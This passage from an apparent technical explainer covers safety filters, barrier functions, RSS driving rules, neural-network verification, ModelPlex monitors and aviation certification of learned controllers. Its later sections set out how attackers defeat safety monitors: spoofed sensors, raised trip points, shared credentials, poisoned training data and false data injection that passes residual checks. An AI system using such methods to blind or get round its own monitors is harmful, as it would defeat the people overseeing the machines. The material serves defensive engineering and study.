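- The distance falls by 20 metres per second. An acceleration of a makes the stopping distance grow at va/b, or 4a metres per second. So h changes at a rate of −20 − 4a.
- With γ = 1 per second, the condition is −20 − 4a ≥ −10, which means that a can be at most −2.5 m/s².

If the primary controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead. A command to brake at 3 m/s² goes through unchanged. The table gives the highest acceleration the filter permits at 20 m/s.

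| Distance to the wall | γ = 1 per second | γ = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 68 m | +2 m/s² | +9 m/s² |
| 60 m | 0 | +5 m/s² |
| 50 m | −2.5 m/s² | 0 |
| 40 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

With a higher γ, the filter starts correcting the primary controller's commands later and then brakes more sharply. Both versions reach full braking at 40 metres, the last point from which the car can still stop.

The same form of h can keep a car in its lane. Ames and colleagues set h to the space left at the side of the lane, minus the distance the car needs to stop drifting sideways. Hobbs and colleagues list other applications, including robotic grasping, two-wheeled self-balancing vehicles and the Robotarium, a laboratory where people can remotely run their own programs on a swarm of robots. A filter suits the Robotarium well because its operators can't check every program in advance.

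### Wrong distances and weak brakes

Now suppose the car's sensor reports that the wall is 50 metres away when it is actually 40 metres away. The car can still just stop in time, but only by immediately braking at the full 5 m/s². But the filter calculates h as 10 metres and permits gentler braking of 2.5 m/s².

The filter still works as designed, keeping the measured distance at or above the stopping distance. But the sensor still reports 10 metres when the car reaches the wall, so the car may be travelling at any speed from which it could stop in 10 metres. The maximum is √(2 × 5 × 10), or 10 metres per second (36 km/h). If the primary controller keeps commanding acceleration, the car hits the wall at about 9.6 metres per second. Even a 1-metre error would allow an impact at up to 3.2 metres per second. The result is the same whatever causes the error, including deliberate spoofing of the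 sensor.

Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that incoming data are within a reasonable range. They give the example of a navigation failure that could make Auto GCAS roll a jet upside down and pull it towards the ground. But a range check would miss the error if a car's sensor wrongly reported a wall 50 metres away, because that is a reasonable distance. A designer who knows that the sensor is never more than 10 metres out can subtract 10 metres from every reading, but the car will then stop 10 metres early whenever the sensor is right.

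A wrong model of the machine causes similar trouble. If the road is wet and the brakes can manage only 4 m/s², a car 50 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second has to brake fully at once. A filter designed for 5 m/s² brakes at only 2.5 m/s² at first and leaves harder braking for later. By the time it commands more than 4 m/s², the car can no longer stop in time, and it hits the wall at about 5 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues describe adding a disturbance to the equations and requiring the filter to keep the machine safe for every disturbance within set limits. This protects the car only if the real disturbance stays within those limits, and wider limits make the filter more cautious.

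The wheeled robot that Jäger and colleagues tested strayed from its path because its monitor used an incomplete model. A filter based on the same equations would have had the same problem.

### No permitted command

A filter may also have no available command that meets its conditions. In their first cruise-control design, Ames and colleagues used a rule of thumb that the distance to the car in front, in metres, should be at least half the speed in km/h. As a barrier function, this is h = D − 1.8v, with v in metres per second. If a car travelling at 20 m/s is 37 metres from a wall, h is 1 metre, so the state counts as safe. But with γ = 1 per second, the filter would have to brake at 10.6 m/s², about twice what the brakes in the example can do. Even at full braking, the car needs 40 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall.

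Ames and colleagues then built the braking limit into h, as the stopping-distance formula does. With that formula, the filter never needs more than full braking as long as h starts at zero or above. For more complicated machines, a suitable function is much harder to find. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) names finding this function and handling actuator limits as the main difficulties in using such filters. Some researchers train a neural network to represent h, but someone then has to prove that the learned function is valid.

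Two rules that are sensible separately can also conflict. Suppose the wall requires the car to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, while a rule about the lorry close behind forbids braking harder than 2 m/s², so no command satisfies both. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that find such conflicts in advance for machines with linear equations and one simple kind of safety limit. A car heading straight for a wall has linear equations, but its stopping distance depends on the square of its speed, so the tests don't apply directly to the h used here.

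Designers can rank the rules so that the filter relaxes the less important one first. Ames and colleagues rank safety above performance, letting the car miss its target speed but not its safe distance. Ranking two conflicting safety rules is harder, because either one may protect somebody's life. Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a backup controller for cases where the filter finds no command that satisfies the safety rules.

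### Safe but stuck

A filter can keep a machine safe and still prevent it from doing its job. Suppose a round pillar stands between a delivery robot and its target, with the robot, the centre of the pillar and the target in a straight line. The primary controller steers straight for the target, and near the pillar the filter removes the forward motion. No sideways motion is left, so the robot stops there permanently, even though it could have driven around the pillar.

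*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that a filter can create several such resting points even if the primary controller alone would always reach its target. The machine returns to some of these points after a small push. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also studies filtered machines that circle endlessly or move away without limit.

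The 2024 paper on advanced filters proposes a partial remedy, a filter that leaves the primary controller's commands unchanged throughout a chosen region around the normal operating point, so it can't disturb routine work there. The filter's design has to meet stricter conditions than an ordinary filter's, which makes a suitable function harder to find.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that can limit a car's commands in a similar way. Researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published it in 2017. Its formulas express five common-sense rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another.

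The rule for following another car assumes that the front car may brake as hard as it can at any moment. The rear car may go on accelerating at up to a during a response time ρ, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. If the rear car's speed is v, the front car's speed is u and the front car can brake at up to B, the minimum gap is

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B.

If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with a response time of 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 56.5 metres. When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car has to brake until the gap is safe again. For a wall in place of the front car and an instant response, the formula gives v²/2b, the stopping distance in the earlier filter.

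The main criticism concerns these assumed values. If the front car has better tyres than expected and brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car can run into it at about 6 metres per second, even though it followed the rule. Allowing for the worst case makes the gap much longer. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 1 m/s² while the front car is on dry road, the minimum gap grows to about 238 metres. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and two co-authors argued in 2019 that allowing for the worst variation in vehicles and roads can make a car too cautious, and that in some situations the rule can't guarantee safety at all. Even the ordinary figure of 56.5 metres is well above the familiar two-second gap, which is 40 metres at this speed, so other drivers would often pull into the space.

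RSS also assumes that other road users behave within reasonable limits, which somebody has to set. Its formulas take their positions and speeds as given, and the 2017 paper deals with sensing errors separately. A car that followed the rules perfectly could therefore still hit a pedestrian if its sensors got the pedestrian's position wrong. But the assumptions are written down as numbers, so a regulator can inspect and dispute them much more easily than a driving style that a network has learned from examples.

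### Hazards missing from the rule

A filter enforces only the rules somebody gave it. The shield on the hot-water tank keeps the water level between its limits but would not stop a heater from making the water scalding. A car's filter that calculates h for the wall ahead does not protect a cyclist at the side unless another rule covers them.

Enforcing one rule can also create a different danger. Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". Preventing collisions comes last because a sudden roll and pull-up can be dangerous in itself. The system must not act while the jet is refuelling in the air, for example, or when it is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. The engineers had to think of each of these exceptions, because none follows from a formula for the distance to the ground.

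Adding more rules makes it harder to see how they interact. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft with one monitor for avoiding the ground and another for staying inside its permitted airspace. The aircraft deals with the most critical danger first, so it may avoid the ground by leaving the permitted airspace. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it would cost much more and take longer to develop. Separate monitors can also be verified one at a time, which is easier.

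## What formal verification proves

Several of the defences described so far depend on a proof, such as the proof that a Simplex backup controller can recover from every state in its recoverable set. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property in every situation the model allows, even if there are infinitely many. Tests cover only the inputs tried, so a controller can pass a million of them and fail on the next. But a proof applies only to the model, which may be a set of equations or the text of a program, and establishes only the stated property.

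For a car with a learned controller, engineers could try to prove any of these statements:

- The neural network never commands an acceleration above 2 m/s². This concerns the network alone.
- The car never hits the wall when the network drives it. This concerns the closed loop of network and machine, so the proof also needs equations for the motor, the brakes and the road.
- The safety monitor always takes over early enough, whatever the network commands. This proof needs the same equations but can leave the network out.

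A neural network proved never to command an acceleration above 2 m/s² can still drive a car into a wall. Zheng and colleagues therefore argue that a proved property of a model gives practical assurance only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system.

### Bounds and cases

Many neural networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't.

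Suppose a very small network controls the car's acceleration. Its input x is the target speed minus the car's speed, between −3 and 3 metres per second. It has two neurons:

- first neuron = ReLU(x + 1)
- second neuron = ReLU(x − 1)
- commanded acceleration = first neuron − second neuron

An engineer wants to prove that the command never exceeds 2 m/s², the limit that the Simplex monitor for the car assumed.

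Bound propagation passes the range of possible inputs through the network, one layer at a time. Since x + 1 is between −2 and 4, the first neuron is between 0 and 4. Since x − 1 is between −4 and 2, the second neuron is between 0 and 2. The command is therefore at most 4 − 0 = 4. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful. It combines the first neuron's highest value with the second neuron's lowest, but the first neuron reaches 4 only when x is 3, which makes the second neuron 2.

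Tighter methods track how each neuron depends on x by using straight lines to bound the ReLU curve above and below. In this range, the first neuron is at most ⅔(x + 3), and the second is at least ⅔(x − 1). Subtracting the second bound from the first cancels x and leaves 8/3, so the command is at most 2.67. This bound is tighter, but it still doesn't prove the property.

Case-splitting completes the proof, because a ReLU neuron is either off or on and its output is a straight line in each case. If the second neuron is off, x is at most 1 and the command equals the first neuron's output, which is at most 2. If the second neuron is on, x is above 1, so the first neuron is on too, and the command is (x + 1) − (x − 1), which is exactly 2.

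Splitting every neuron is impractical for a larger network because each split doubles the number of cases, and 300 neurons give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification tools therefore compute bounds first, split a neuron only where the bounds are too loose, and recompute the bounds for each case. If the property is false, the search may find a counterexample, an input that violates the property. For instance, x = 1 disproves the claim that the command never exceeds 1.5. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on that input.

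### Reluplex and ACAS Xu

Katz, Barrett and colleagues had an early success with *Reluplex* (2017), a program built on the simplex method. This method is a standard way of solving linear inequalities and is unrelated to the Simplex architecture. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, Reluplex lets a neuron's input and output temporarily break the ReLU rule, then repairs them during the search. It splits a neuron into cases only when it has to, and often it doesn't have to. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), this let it verify networks ten times larger than earlier methods could.

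The test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype used 45 neural networks of 300 neurons each. Each network receives five numbers describing the two aircraft's positions and movements, and scores five possible pieces of advice. One property requires that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network does not advise that there is no conflict.

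The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools can now solve all 186 of the same problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The tools proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Engineers can use those counterexamples to correct the networks.

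### The 2026 competition

The VNN-COMP competition has compared tools for verifying neural networks every year since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and eleven in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with case-splitting and solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems (94%). The table shows its results on six of the 24 sets of problems.

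| Task of the network | Parameters | Average time limit | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 350 s | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Indoor objects | 0.5–7.4 million | 210 s | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
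| Large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall 94% depends on which problems people submitted, so it isn't the chance of success on a new network. Network size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the table had no unsolved problems, partly because some of its properties allow only one pixel of the photograph to change.

The traffic-sign result matters most for a car. Two of the three networks recognised more than 95% of the German signs in their test set. For each network, the tools checked whether a chosen picture would keep its label if no pixel changed by more than a set amount. The five amounts ranged from 1 to 15 brightness steps on a scale of 255. No tool proved this for any picture at any of the five amounts. In 36 of the 45 problems, α,β-CROWN found an altered picture within the allowed range that the network labelled differently.

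A successful proof about images can cover very little. The properties for indoor objects cover slight movements or turns of the camera, for example a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot's camera moves much further whenever the robot drives. Nobody has a formula for all the pictures of a stop sign in fog or behind a branch, so nobody can state the property that would have to be proved for a car.

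Designers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but the network then makes more mistakes on ordinary images. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, submitted such networks, which sort small photographs into ten classes. One network classified 84% of unaltered photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66% that the answer was correct and would stay the same if pixels changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures for the corresponding network were 57% and 35%.

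The verification tools also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools. The winner had one, another tool had 94, and a third had 955 after a late programming error spoiled its counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers produced in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second and had none, but that doesn't prove the tool is correct. The organisers want tools to eventually output full proofs that a separate program can check.

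Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The command in the two-neuron example can reach exactly 2 m/s², so a rounding error could push it slightly over the proved limit. Designing the monitor for 2.01 m/s² would solve this. The problem is harder to avoid when a proof depends on which of two nearly equal scores is higher.

### Barrier certificates

To prove that the car never hits the wall, an engineer has to consider its motion over an unlimited time. A barrier certificate lets the engineer do this without calculating the car's whole path. It is a function B of the machine's state, like the control barrier function in a safety filter. B must be zero or positive in every state where the machine may start and negative in every unsafe state. As in the safety filter, there is also a limit on how fast B may fall, and B may not fall at all once it reaches zero. The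 filter enforces this limit by changing commands, whereas here the engineer proves that the controller keeps to it without a filter.

For the car, B can again be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres from the wall, and can brake at up to 5 m/s², B is zero. If the network brakes at 5 m/s², the distance to the wall and the stopping distance both shrink at 20 metres per second, so B stays at zero. If it brakes at only 4 m/s², the stopping distance shrinks at 16 metres per second while the distance to the wall still shrinks at 20, so B falls below zero and the proof fails. The verification tool therefore has to show that the network brakes at 5 m/s² in every state where B is zero, which it can do by checking the network's output without predicting the car's later motion.

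That works if the network receives distance and speed as numbers. If it receives camera images, the proof also needs a model of the camera. In one set of competition problems, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images, and a second network generates those images from the aircraft's position and heading. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, but their proofs cover only generated images, and a real camera may capture a puddle or a parked van that the second network never generates.

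### Checking a learned certificate during operation

Finding B by hand is difficult for a complicated machine, so researchers often train another neural network to serve as B. A verification tool then looks for states where the conditions fail, and the training program uses these states to correct the network. These two steps repeat until the tool finds no more failures or runs out of time.

The work of checking a certificate grows very quickly with the number of variables. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, compare checking a grid of points across all states with checking points along the path the machine takes. If each variable needs 100 points, a grid over six variables needs a trillion, while the path needs about 100. They therefore propose checking the certificate while the machine runs, and only near its current state.

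At each step, the monitor calculates a region containing every state the machine could reach within a set time. This calculation requires the limits on the controller's commands, but no knowledge of how the controller works. If the region contains no unsafe state, the machine carries on. Otherwise, the monitor finds where the neural network B passes through zero between the current state and the unsafe one. It divides the states there into pieces. Within each piece, the same neurons are on, so B is linear and easy to check. The monitor then checks the neighbouring pieces that the machine could reach. If a condition fails anywhere, it gives a warning and can switch to a backup controller.

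The monitor has to look far enough ahead for the backup to act. The car needs 4 seconds to stop from 20 metres per second. If the monitor receives a new state every 0.1 seconds and takes up to 0.1 seconds to calculate, it has to look 4.2 seconds ahead to cover the stop, the calculation and the wait for the next result.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated satellite approaching another. They first tried to verify each of four learned certificates in full. The two smallest passed, after 50 and 253 seconds. Verification of a larger one, with eight layers of 16 neurons, produced no result within two hours, and the largest failed verification within about 6 seconds. The researchers then ran the monitor on 323 simulated approaches for each certificate.

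| Certificate | Full verification | Warnings, looking 4 s ahead | Warnings, looking 20 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Passed | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Passed | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | No answer in 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | Failed | 5 | 181 |

The monitor thus found faults in a certificate that full verification could neither confirm nor reject. Its calculations took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, and the satellite's controller acts every 100 milliseconds. But the guarantee requires every calculation to finish on time, which an average doesn't show. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor can need more computation near the edge of the certified region, which is also where a backup has the least time to act.

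A warning means the certificate is wrong somewhere the satellite might go, not that the satellite is about to leave its safe region. If every warning ended the approach, looking 20 seconds ahead with the largest certificate would stop 56% of approaches. Looking only 4 seconds ahead would stop fewer than 2% but leave the backup less time.

### ModelPlex

A safety monitor can also contain errors, such as an engineer's algebra mistake in its switching rule. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University published in 2014, derives the monitor's checks from the safety proof.

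The engineer writes a single model of the controller and the physics. For the car, the model might allow any acceleration from −5 to 2 m/s² if the car could still stop afterwards, and otherwise require braking at 5 m/s². The engineer then proves that a car following this model never hits the wall. The model doesn't describe how the controller chooses among the permitted commands, so the proof applies to a neural network as well as to a hand-written rule.

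ModelPlex then checks whether any run of the model leads from the last state, given the command, to the new state the sensors report. It solves the equations of motion in advance, through a series of proved steps, so that each check requires only a few inequalities that a small computer can evaluate quickly. One set of inequalities checks a command before the motor receives it. Another compares successive sensor readings to check that the car moves as the model predicts.

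Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s on a wet road, where its brakes can slow it at no more than 4 m/s². The controller commands braking at 5 m/s². After a tenth of a second, the model predicts a speed of 19.5 m/s, but the car is still travelling at 19.6 m/s. No run of the model matches the measured speed, so the check fails and the monitor switches to its emergency action.

The proof covers the car only up to this point. The emergency action is hard braking, which the car is already doing. If it began braking 43 metres from the wall, as the model allows, it will hit the wall at about 27 km/h. The car was unlikely to detect the problem earlier, because gentle braking at 2 m/s² works equally well on wet and dry roads. As with a safety filter, the engineer could allow for brakes as weak as 4 m/s², but the car would then have to brake earlier on every road.

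Real sensors also have small errors, so the inequalities need some tolerance to keep the monitor from repeatedly raising false alarms. With a wider tolerance, the monitor takes longer to detect small departures from the model.

### Bugs around verified programs

Engineers can also prove properties of ordinary programs, including the program that runs a safety monitor. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied three systems with computer-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each system, several computers work together to provide one service. By reading and testing the code, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or make them return wrong results.

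The bugs were in the written specification, the tools, and the thin layer of unproved code that connects the protocol (the rules by which the computers coordinate) to the rest of the computer. None was in the proved protocols. The researchers had spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs, according to a passage of the paper that Faria (2017) quoted on a mailing list for safety engineers.

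MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* explain how a formally verified program can still fail. The program relies on an unverified operating system to send its messages, and its proof may assume something false about the operating system. The specification may also be too weak, for example by leaving open whether the verified system can carry out the same request twice.

These were research systems for storing and coordinating data, so the count of 16 can't be applied to machinery. But a safety monitor has the same kinds of connection. If the driver software reports distance in feet and the verified monitor reads the number as metres, a wall 40 metres away will register as 131 metres away. The monitor will follow its proved rule and brake far too late. Engineers therefore need to test a verified monitor together with its sensors and brakes, concentrating on the connections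 that the proof left out.

### Replaced programs and false inputs

A proof about a neural network applies only to one set of weights. Retraining changes the weights, so engineers have to verify the network again. If an attacker replaces the network or the monitor, or a memory fault changes a single weight, the old proof is still mathematically valid, but it no longer describes the software running in the car.

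The maker therefore needs separate evidence that the computer is running the verified program. A start-up check can compare the stored program with an approved copy, but the check could also be replaced. A formally verified operating-system kernel, such as seL4, can help keep other software from altering the monitor if the hardware works as the kernel's proofs assume.

False inputs are a different problem, because the verified program is still running. In the two-neuron example, suppose the car is going 2 metres per second too fast, so x is −2 and the correct command is zero. A false speed reading changes x to 2, so the network commands 2 m/s². The proved property still holds, since the command doesn't exceed 2 m/s², but the car speeds up when it should not.

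Like a safety filter, a proof about the closed loop relies on the measured state matching the real one. ModelPlex compares successive readings, so it would catch a sudden jump in a sensor's readings. It would miss false readings that follow the model's equations, which an attacker who knows the model can calculate.

### Aviation certification

Proofs could help certify learned components in aircraft. The manufacturer Collins Aerospace gave the competition its networks for estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts, partly to encourage research that would help with certification. One property it wanted to check was monotonicity, meaning that the estimate moves in the expected direction when a given measurement changes.

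Existing aviation standards expect engineers to trace every piece of software back to a requirement, which isn't possible for the numbers in a trained network. Since 2019, a joint committee has been writing a standard to fill this gap. The committee brings together SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment. SAE calls the standard ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324.

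The standard is late. In mid-2025, EUROCAE aimed to publish it by the end of that year. By August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to US regulators, gave a target of June 2026. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and planned a second ballot for March 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, showed it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The standard has already missed two target dates, so another delay would not be surprising.

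The draft's scope is narrow. According to the presentation, the first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It excludes information security and human factors, and applies only up to assurance level C, on a scale where A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. It would not cover a network that flies an airliner by itself. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

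Within that scope, the draft relies mainly on a controlled development process and measured performance. The presentation treats safety in machine learning as meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. This is more practical than demanding proofs that nobody can yet produce for large vision networks, but very rare failures remain difficult to test for. The limit at level C is a reasonable response.

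Regulators are also writing their own guidance. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) took comments until 12 August on a proposed new issue of its AI concept paper. The proposal adds reinforcement learning and covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. In *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) found that the American and European approaches still differed, so a manufacturer may have to prepare different evidence for each.

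## Why a monitor on the same infrastructure protects weakly

A proof about a safety monitor assumes that the monitor receives true readings, runs the verified program and can send commands to the brakes or valves. If the monitor uses the same sensors, computer, network or passwords as the primary controller, an attacker who has compromised the controller may be able to make these assumptions false at will. A shared dependency is anything that both the controller and the monitor need in order to work correctly.

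### Observing, deciding and acting

In the earlier example, a learned controller holds the gas in a chemical vessel at 8 bar, and the vessel ruptures at 16 bar. The safety monitor must get a true pressure reading and correctly decide whether the pressure has passed 10 bar. If it has, the shutoff valve must then close.

An attacker can defeat the monitor at any of these steps. If the sensor reports 8 bar while the gas is at 14, the monitor works as designed and does nothing. If somebody has raised the trip point to 20 bar, the vessel bursts before the monitor acts. If the command to close never reaches the valve, the valve stays open even when the reading and the trip point are correct.

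An attacker needs to reach only one of the three steps, so the designer has to protect them all. If the attacker has an independent 5% chance of reaching each step, the chance of reaching at least one is about 14%. A shared dependency can make that chance much higher, because an attacker who has taken over the primary controller may already control the dependency.

| Shared dependency | Step that fails | Could the monitor notice? |
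|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Observing | Only if the false readings contradict each other, the laws of motion or a sensor the attacker can't reach |
| Processor and operating system | All three | No, because the attacker can change the monitor itself |
| Network | Observing and acting | It can notice missing messages, but altered ones only if it can check who sent them |
| Credentials and engineering workstation | Deciding | Rarely, because the change looks like authorised maintenance |
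| Update channel | Deciding | Not if the false update carries a valid signature |
| Training data | Deciding, or observing through a learned detector | No, because it has learned the same mistake |
| Actuator path | Acting | Often, because the machine doesn't respond, but it may have no other way to act |

The processor and operating system are the most dangerous components for a controller and its monitor to share. The operating system decides which programs run and which parts of memory each may change, so an attacker who controls it can stop the monitor, alter its limits or replace its output. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) points out that early Simplex designs kept the primary controller, the backup and the monitor in application software, so their safety guarantee also depended on the operating system behaving correctly.

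Programs that watch a computer for signs of a break-in have the same problem when they run on the computer they watch. Garfinkel and Rosenblum explain in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* that an attacker who takes over the operating system often takes over such a program too, and can then blind it or make it report misleading data. The program also usually fails open, meaning that if the program crashes, the computer keeps running without it. A safety monitor that runs as another program beside the primary controller can fail in the same way, leaving the machine running unchecked.

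Shared credentials are easier to overlook, because a diagram of the equipment doesn't show them. Engineers program a plant's controllers from a computer called an engineering workstation. The monitor may have its own sensor, processor and valve, but if the same workstation and password can change its settings, an intruder at that workstation can raise the trip point from 10 bar to 20. The monitor can't distinguish this from an engineer's legitimate change. It keeps comparing the pressure with the new limit, and all its internal tests pass.

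If one supplier delivers the software for both the learned controller and the monitor, a single false update can change both, perhaps at many plants at once. Adding machine learning may also give attackers a new route to a plant's controllers. According to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other government agencies, some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work.

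Shared training data weaken a monitor only if it also uses machine learning. A monitor that enforces a fixed pressure limit of 10 bar has no training data to corrupt. But a car's monitor might use a detector trained on the same images as the primary controller. If somebody has deliberately added pictures of mirrored walls labelled as open road, both systems will mistake such a wall for open road, and the monitor won't stop the car. Testing may not reveal this, since the test images often come from the same collection.

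The actuator path is the only row where the monitor can often detect that something is wrong. If it has commanded the valve to close and the pressure keeps rising, the command has not worked. Without a second valve, though, the monitor can only raise an alarm.

### Two situations with the same readings

False sensor readings set a limit that no improvement in the monitor's program can remove. Suppose a car's monitor receives only the distance to a wall, from radar, and the car's speed, from the wheels. It has to brake when the wall is 48.5 metres away, as in the Simplex example. Now compare two situations:

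- The car is 60 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, and the readings are true. It should carry on.
- The car is 40 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, but an attacker has made the radar report 20 metres too much. It should already be braking.

In both situations, the monitor receives a distance of 60 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second, then 58 metres and the same speed a tenth of a second later, and so on. The same program gives the same output for the same inputs, so the monitor brakes either in both situations or in neither. Braking in both results in a false trip in one of them, while braking in neither results in a missed trip in the other.

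Making the monitor choose at random doesn't help. If it brakes with probability p on these readings, it makes a false trip with probability p in the first situation and misses the danger with probability 1 − p in the second. A monitor that brakes needlessly in only 1 of 1,000 such approaches will therefore miss 999 of 1,000 such attacks. A larger neural network, a formal proof or a second monitor that uses the same radar and wheel sensors would not change this trade-off.

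Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give this argument a general form. Let y(x, u, t) be the readings at time t from a machine that started in state x while an attacker made changes u. An attack is undetectable if, for some other starting state x′,

y(x, u, t) = y(x′, 0, t) at every time t.

The right-hand side describes a machine that nobody is attacking. In the car example, x is 40 metres from the wall, x′ is 60 metres, and u adds 20 metres to the radar reading.

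The condition has to hold at every moment, which makes an attack harder. If the attacker began adding 20 metres halfway through the approach, the reported distance would jump from 40 metres to 60 in a tenth of a second, which is impossible for a car. Pasqualetti and colleagues call a monitor static if it checks each set of readings separately, and dynamic if it also uses the machine's equations to compare readings over time. A dynamic monitor, such as a ModelPlex monitor, would detect the jump, but a static one would miss it.

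An active monitor also sends the machine small test signals, such as a brief touch of the brakes, and checks the response. This exposes an attacker who plays back old readings, because the recording doesn't contain the response to the new test. But the radar that reports 20 metres too much would still pass, because braking changes the false distance in the same way as the true one. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that, for machines described by linear equations, an active monitor can do no better than a dynamic one against the worst attacks.

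They assume an attacker who knows the machine's equations and its exact state at all times, which few real attackers would. But real sensors are noisy, so the monitor has to tolerate small mismatches, and an attacker can exploit that. If it allows a difference of 1 metre per second between wheel speed and the rate at which the radar distance falls, a false distance reading can drift by 10 metres in ten seconds without being detected.

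A safety monitor also doesn't have to detect the attack itself. The vessel's monitor, for example, shuts off the gas at 10 bar whatever raised the pressure. So an attack that is undetectable in the mathematical sense may still be harmless. It becomes dangerous when the false readings stay within safe limits while the machine's actual state does not.

### What the remaining true readings can do

In the second part of their work, Pasqualetti and colleagues designed monitors that detect every attack that any monitor could detect. The defender then needs enough true readings to make undetectable attacks impossible.

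A monitor needs fewer true readings to detect an attack than to identify which components the attacker has altered. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that some attack on k components can escape identification exactly when some attack on 2k or fewer can escape detection. Suppose a machine is laid out so that an attacker has to alter at least five components to escape detection. A dynamic monitor can then detect any attack on up to four, but it can be sure of identifying the altered components only if there are at most two.

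Detecting a false sensor reading may be enough for a car, because it can brake without knowing which sensor is wrong. An aircraft has to keep flying on some set of readings, so it needs more independent sensors than a car for the same protection.

### False data in a power grid

The best-known example of false readings that pass a check comes from power grids. A grid's control centre receives measurements from many meters, and a few of them are usually wrong. Software therefore estimates the state of the whole grid from all the measurements together, and uses that estimate to detect readings that are inconsistent with the rest. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) showed when this check fails.

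In the simplified model they used, the readings are

z = Hx + e.

Here z is the list of m meter readings, and x is the list of n unknown quantities describing the grid's state. The matrix H follows from the lines' connections and electrical properties, and e is the meters' ordinary error. The software finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings. It then computes the residual ‖z − Hx̂‖, which measures how much of the readings the fit leaves unexplained, and raises an alarm if the residual is above a threshold.

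One broken meter usually leaves a large residual, because its reading is inconsistent with those of the other meters. But adding false amounts equal to Hc, for any list of numbers c, leaves the residual unchanged. The readings become H(x + c) + e, which is what untampered meters with the same small errors would have shown if the grid had been in the state x + c. The estimate therefore shifts by c and still passes the check.

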